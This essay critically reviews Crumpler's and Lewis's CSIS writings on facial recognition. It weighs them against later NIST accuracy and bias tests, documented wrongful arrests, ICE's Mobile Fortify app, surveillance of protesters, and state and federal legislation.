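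Auditing the results might be easier than auditing the training data. NIST already measures error rates for different groups without seeing that data, and a buyer should care more about those rates than about how the developer achieved them. Neither kind of audit would catch every problem, because some missed matches come from bad photography. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, for example, and a fixed camera may photograph very tall or short people at a bad angle. Buyers therefore need to test the system where they plan to use it.

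Crumpler's last concern was the watchlists that police search, a problem he says better technology cannot solve. African American men are overrepresented in mugshot databases, so police would identify and track them more often even if the software were equally accurate for everyone.

The problem is worse than Crumpler suggests, because an unbalanced watchlist also produces more mistakes. Software mostly confuses people of the same sex and similar background, so an innocent person is more likely to get a false match if the database contains many similar faces. Even if error rates are equal, members of a group with four times as many faces in the database can expect roughly four times as many false matches per search.

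### Tests since 2020

Crumpler was right that accuracy would keep improving. According to ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), an NEC algorithm missed 0.15 percent of people when false positives were limited to one search in 1,000. The best algorithms in early 2020 missed 4 to 7 percent at that limit, so if the databases were of similar size, the miss rate fell by a factor of at least 25 in about four years.

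Newer results are mostly rankings. In July 2025 QazSmartVision led five categories of NIST's identification test, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade, July FRTE*. In August 2026 the French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced it had come first in most categories, including a search of mugshots of 12 million people. It also said it had cut its errors on a visa and border test by more than 40 percent since 2025, but it did not give the error rates.

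Progress on bias is less clear. IDEMIA's chief technology officer said in 2025 that biases in the company's identification algorithm were "no longer measurable", according to Biometric Update's *New NIST FRTE evaluations see strong showing from Idemia on mugshots*. But Grother's 2026 slides show one identification algorithm that returned a false positive in about one of every 16 searches for East Asian women, compared with about one in 1,300 for Eastern European men.

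Even strong vendors still have this problem. Innovatrics was among the most accurate companies in NIST's verification test in early 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. In Grother's figures for one of its algorithms, the false match rate for young men was one in 1,550 for West Africans and one in 24,000 for Eastern Europeans. Crumpler expected better technology and training data to slowly eliminate bias. That may have happened for some algorithms, but high accuracy does not guarantee that an algorithm is free of bias.

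### Laboratory scores and real use

Critics of laboratory scores can find much of their evidence in NIST's own work. The mugshots used in its tests mostly show cooperative people photographed with an attendant present. Real databases contain more unusable photos and clerical errors, customers may run old software, and the tests don't include human reviewers.

Grother says a search with a recent leading algorithm will succeed every time if the person is in the database, the stored photo is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image and its quality is good enough. Police looking for a stranger on security footage often cannot meet these conditions. Even when the conditions are met, Grother's claim carries caveats about twins, covered faces, deliberate attacks and demographics.

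Poor images can also cause false positives, a problem Crumpler does not discuss. Grother shows that very small, blurry faces can get high similarity scores with the wrong person, and that false matches become more common as the head turns away from the camera. An operator who sets a threshold using good portraits may therefore get more false matches than expected when the images come from a street camera.

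Difficult photos are much less of an obstacle than they were. Grother added his 2004 portrait to a database of 12 million other people and searched for himself with ten algorithms. They ranked him first, with a high score, even from a 2014 photo with his head turned 90 degrees, though they still failed on a few other photos. One man's photos are only a demonstration, but Crumpler's 2017 video results are clearly no longer a good guide to what the best software can do.

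### Risk from systems that work

Crumpler argues in both essays that the greatest risks will increasingly come from cases where "the technology works exactly as it is meant to". Better software attracts more users, and widespread use in public places would let governments and companies record where people go and what they do. Crumpler feared that this could lead to economic exploitation, political manipulation and discrimination. A law that only required accuracy would not prevent these harms, and might encourage them by making the systems more attractive.

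I find this convincing as an argument about surveillance, but it does not show that harm from mistakes will shrink. If the error rate falls tenfold and police run twenty times as many searches, errors will harm twice as many people. Crumpler expected use to grow, so he needed to say how fast. He did accept that protections against misidentification "will always be important".

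## The 2021 reports with Lewis on rules for facial recognition

In three reports for CSIS, Crumpler and Lewis set out how the United States should govern facial recognition. They opposed bans, but wanted Congress to pass a national privacy law and to write federal rules stricter for a police search than for an airport gate. Many of their proposals were sensible, but they were too confident that American police and federal agencies already used the software with restraint.

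### Dates, bylines and funding

The three CSIS reports are *Questions about Facial Recognition* (2021), *How Does Facial Recognition Work?* (undated) and *Facial Recognition Technology*. The cover of the last is dated September 2021 and lists Lewis and Crumpler as the authors.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) supported the first report and paid for part of the second. DHS and NEC Corporation of America supported the third, according to CSIS's acknowledgments. NEC sells facial recognition software and DHS uses it on travelers, so both had an interest in rules that would let its use continue. The reports disclose this support, but the third calls DHS's border system "a success story worth heeding", and readers might trust that judgment more if it came from someone DHS wasn't funding.

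The speakers at a CSIS discussion on September 29, 2021 also had ties to the technology. CSIS's *Exploring the Applications of Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) lists two DHS officials, a lobbyist from the Security Industry Association, and Lewis as speakers, but not Crumpler.

### The proposed rules

Lewis and Crumpler thought much of the public argument about facial recognition was really about facial characterization, which guesses traits such as gender, age or emotion from a single face. The two need different rules. A shop can use characterization to count male and female customers without identifying anyone, but police in China can also use it to get alerts when a camera detects a Uyghur face.

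They overstated this point. In the third report, they wrote that claims of inaccuracy "are either out of date or mistakenly talking about facial characterization". But the NIST tests that Crumpler had relied on in 2020 found large differences in accuracy between groups in facial recognition itself. In the first 2021 report, he and Lewis had also written that the average vendor "still struggles" to match the reliability of the leaders.

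The third report covers commercial, government and police use but leaves out defense and intelligence. These are its main safeguards:

- Laws would state what each kind of user may do and when a search needs a warrant.
- Agencies would tell the public how they use the software. Lewis and Crumpler saw "no domestic use case where transparency cannot be required".
- Rules would fix which images an agency may store and for how long, and would stop it from quietly reusing them for another purpose.
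- Software could confirm a traveler's identity on its own if people were free to opt out. Police would have to investigate further before acting on a match.
- Agencies would assess the effects on privacy, publish accuracy figures and replace old algorithms often. Congress might set minimum accuracy levels for sensitive uses.
- People would have a quick way to get errors corrected, as with the "no-fly" lists, and could go to court if that failed.

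The first report adds that defendants should learn when police have used facial recognition, so that they can challenge it.

Lewis and Crumpler rejected bans partly because they thought them futile. They argued that stopping the development of facial recognition would require stopping the development of AI. This is an odd reply to people who mostly wanted to stop government agencies from using facial recognition. A city can forbid its police to run searches without interfering with research, and Lewis and Crumpler themselves counted two states and 19 municipalities that had already banned government use. Their better argument is that bans give up real benefits. They called the technology "irreplaceable" for public safety, citing the storming of the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, where police later used it to identify rioters.

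They also feared that a patchwork of state and city laws would slow innovation and raise costs, but their survey shows that these laws already included many of the safeguards they wanted. They found three major state laws and nine local ones regulating government use, but only bills in Congress. Washington State required agencies to publish a report at least 90 days before using a system, test it under real conditions and tell defendants about searches before trial. Police there could not treat a match alone as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. According to the report, Massachusetts required a warrant for searches in criminal investigations. Utah limited police searches to felonies and violent crimes, and two employees had to agree that a match was probable before police received it.

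### Wrongful arrests

In the first report, Lewis and Crumpler compare three known false arrests (those of Nijeer Parks, Michael Oliver and Robert Williams) with "roughly 10 million arrests annually". This makes the risk look tiny, but police made most of those 10 million arrests without facial recognition. The right denominator is the number of arrests in which police used the software, which Lewis and Crumpler do not give.

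The number of arrests in which police used facial recognition is missing, and it could reverse the conclusion. Lewis and Crumpler say there are "thousands" of false arrests that do not involve facial recognition. Five thousand a year, for example, would be one in every 2,000 arrests. Three false arrests involving facial recognition would match that rate if police had used it in 6,000 arrests over the same period. The rate would be a tenth as high if they had used it in 60,000 arrests, and ten times as high if they had used it in 600.

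Three was probably also an undercount. A wrongly arrested person can blame the software only after learning that police used it, and an innocent person who accepted a plea deal might never find out. The OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025) notes that limited disclosure requirements hide the full extent of the problem.

In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, an article for the ACLU, Yu and Wessler describe how Maryland police came to suspect Kimberlee Williams of bank fraud although she lived in Oklahoma. A bank investigator sent a picture of the suspect to an email list, and someone on the list ran a facial recognition search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in one county about the search, but told police in two others only that the suspect had been "recognized". According to Yu and Wessler,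 police then concealed the search from the court when they applied for a warrant. Guards at a military base detained Williams in June 2021, and she spent six months in jail. She was arrested before the third report came out, but the ACLU only added her to its list in 2026, bringing the number of known cases to 14.

*Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, from the Federation of American Scientists, gives a lower count of at least nine documented cases as of March 2026. But the ACLU's list leaves out Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested in 2024, so the total is at least 15. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* also gives a total of 15, but it calls Robert Dillon the fifteenth case, and he was already on the ACLU's list.

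The rise from three cases to 15 shows that the early ones were not a passing problem. It does not prove that facial recognition has become more dangerous, since the newer total covers more years and perhaps many more searches. Some of the later mistakes were easy to check. Dillon told police he had been more than 300 miles from the crime, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026). Angela Lipps was in Tennessee when US marshals arrested her for police in Fargo, North Dakota. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that she is suing Fargo and a detective for $10 million.

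Lewis and Crumpler reply that people make mistakes too. In all three cases they discuss, a witness had wrongly confirmed the match, and they doubt that witnesses would do better without software. FAS similarly calls such errors "as much human as machine".

But the software can cause the witness's mistake. If police put an innocent lookalike found by the software in a lineup with people who look less like the suspect, a witness is likely to choose the lookalike. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to such lineups. Lewis and Crumpler themselves point out that the witness in Robert Williams's case was a contractor who had seen only grainy footage of the crime. The contractor's choice therefore added very little evidence beyond the match.

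Lewis and Crumpler expected better training and policies to remove much of the risk. They noted that Detroit's police had changed their rules after arresting Robert Williams. In February 2023, the same department arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, although the suspect in the photo did not look pregnant. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit officers can no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo lineup. Facial recognition searches have fallen by 91 percent since 2023, according to OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). Binding limits seem to have worked better than the department's first reform, though police may also have lost some useful leads.

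### Matches as leads

Lewis and Crumpler also state in the first report that police "only use facial recognition to generate leads". As evidence, they quote the New York police and the Justice Department describing their own practice. The New York police said they had never arrested anyone "based solely" on a match, but that doesn't rule out arrests with little other evidence. In Kimberlee Williams's case, the only other evidence was the detectives' opinion that the faces in two photos looked similar.

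Officers do not always follow written policies. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 896* describes reports that officers across the country built cases on uncorroborated matches. According to Osorio's complaint, Florence police policy treated matches only as leads, but detective Ryan Kilmer failed to verify Osorio's identity. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

On November 6, 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss Osorio's suit. As ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports, the judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The court has not yet decided whether Kilmer made such an arrest.

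### The case for a ban

Many civil rights groups would object to police use of facial recognition even if the software made no mistakes. New America's June 2021 statement, *Civil Rights Concerns Regarding Law Enforcement Use of Face Recognition Technology*, warns that police use "dramatically expands law enforcement's power" and threatens freedom of expression and association. It adds that more than half of American adults were already in databases used for criminal investigations. In *Statement of Bertram Lee*, Lee told a congressional hearing on behalf of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, that surveillance technology makes communities of color less safe. In Lee's view, police use of facial recognition further exposes people of color to "the systemic racism of the criminal-legal system".

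The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, wanted Congress to suspend police use of facial recognition. CDT's *Recognizing the Threats* (2021) notes that members of both parties had agreed at a House hearing that police use seriously threatened privacy and civil rights.

Some of the bans in Lewis and Crumpler's survey were similar, ending only when legislators expressly authorized the technology. Supporters of such a moratorium could agree with Lewis and Crumpler on many of the eventual rules, but they disagreed about what should happen in the meantime, which matters a great deal if Congress takes years to act. A moratorium would stop searches, including useful ones, until then, while the approach in the reports would let agencies keep searching without the federal safeguards that Lewis and Crumpler considered necessary.

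### Surveillance and immigration enforcement

In his 2020 CSIS essay on bias, Crumpler warned that the main risks would increasingly come from systems that work as intended. A year later, he and Lewis wrote that fears of facial recognition expanding invasive government surveillance were "unsupported by evidence", pointing to American law, institutions and democratic culture.

One can believe that accurate software makes surveillance easier and still think American institutions will limit it. But the later report is much more dismissive, and it doesn't explain whether Crumpler had changed his mind or accepted Lewis's wording. Lewis may have led the project, since he announced the coming survey of state and local laws in a commentary he wrote alone, *Regulating Facial Recognition Technology* (Lewis, 2021).

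The first report also says that US police had "never" used the software to passively monitor demonstrators, only to identify people suspected of crimes. CDT's *Transparency and Policy Recommendations for Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition* (2024) cites a June 2021 story in the Sun Sentinel newspaper, which reported that police in Florida had run scans to identify peaceful protesters.

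In 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, began using a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to identify people on the street from a photo. ICE does not let people refuse a scan, and the photos stay on file for 15 years, including those of US citizens and those that match nobody. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* cites a WIRED report from February 2026 that ICE had used the app 100,000 times. The app draws on databases of more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

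Mobile Fortify sends photos to the Traveler Verification Service, which checks passengers on international flights. DHS now uses this travel system to identify people on the street. Lewis and Crumpler had praised facial recognition at the border but warned against reusing images for new purposes. NEC supplies the app, and its American arm helped fund their third report. DHS named the supplier in its 2025 inventory of AI systems, which Techdirt covered in *Facial Recognition Tech Used To Hunt Migrants*.

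ICE also appears to treat a match as much more than a lead. Stanley, an ACLU analyst, quotes Representative Bennie Thompson as saying that ICE officials called a match a "definitive" determination of a person's status. Thompson said they told him an officer could ignore a birth certificate that contradicted it. But the app gave two different wrong names for one detained woman in Oregon, according to 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*.

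EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025) notes that an earlier DHS policy prohibited using facial recognition as the "sole basis" for enforcement. WIRED later found that DHS had removed department-wide limits on the technology. Lewis and Crumpler had cited a similar Justice Department promise about protesters as progress, but an agency can withdraw its own promises. The DHS change supports their call for legislation and weakens their claim that existing safeguards were strong.

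Local police are getting the same kind of tool. In *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, Cox (2026) revealed that ICE planned to give an app to police who work with it, potentially in more than a thousand agencies. The app compares a face with over 250 million government records, then shows the officer either an instruction not to detain the person or a code for getting more information from ICE. NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026) reports that the app launched in September 2025, so officers may already be using it.

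At a congressional hearing in June 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin acknowledged that the department had used facial recognition on protesters and said it had identified people who attended protests in both Oregon and New Jersey. Activists and journalists interviewed for NPR's *ICE has spun a massive surveillance web* (2026) said agents had photographed their faces, called them by name or led them to their own homes. DHS told NPR that its methods are constitutional and respect privacy, and the administration denies keeping a database of protesters.

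Substantial evidence now supports fears of expanding surveillance. The United States is still not equivalent to China, because reporters obtained some of these documents through public records requests and people can challenge police in court.

### Laws since 2021

One safeguard, the rule that police need more than a match, has made clear progress. Indiana has put a protection like Detroit's into state law, according to Yu and Wessler, and a New Jersey committee has advanced a bill limiting the use of matches in arrest warrants. Local bans also remain common, and more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions forbid police from using facial recognition at all.

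Congress had passed no comparable federal rules by January 2024, according to CDT, and its members were still proposing them in 2026. IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026) reports that in September, Representative Pramila Jayapal and four other Democrats reintroduced a bill to stop federal agencies from using facial recognition. Agencies would need explicit permission from Congress to use such systems, according to Kimery's *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (2026). House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Mobile Fortify Fact Sheet* describes a narrower proposal that would restrict the app to ports of entry and stop DHS from sharing such tools with local police.
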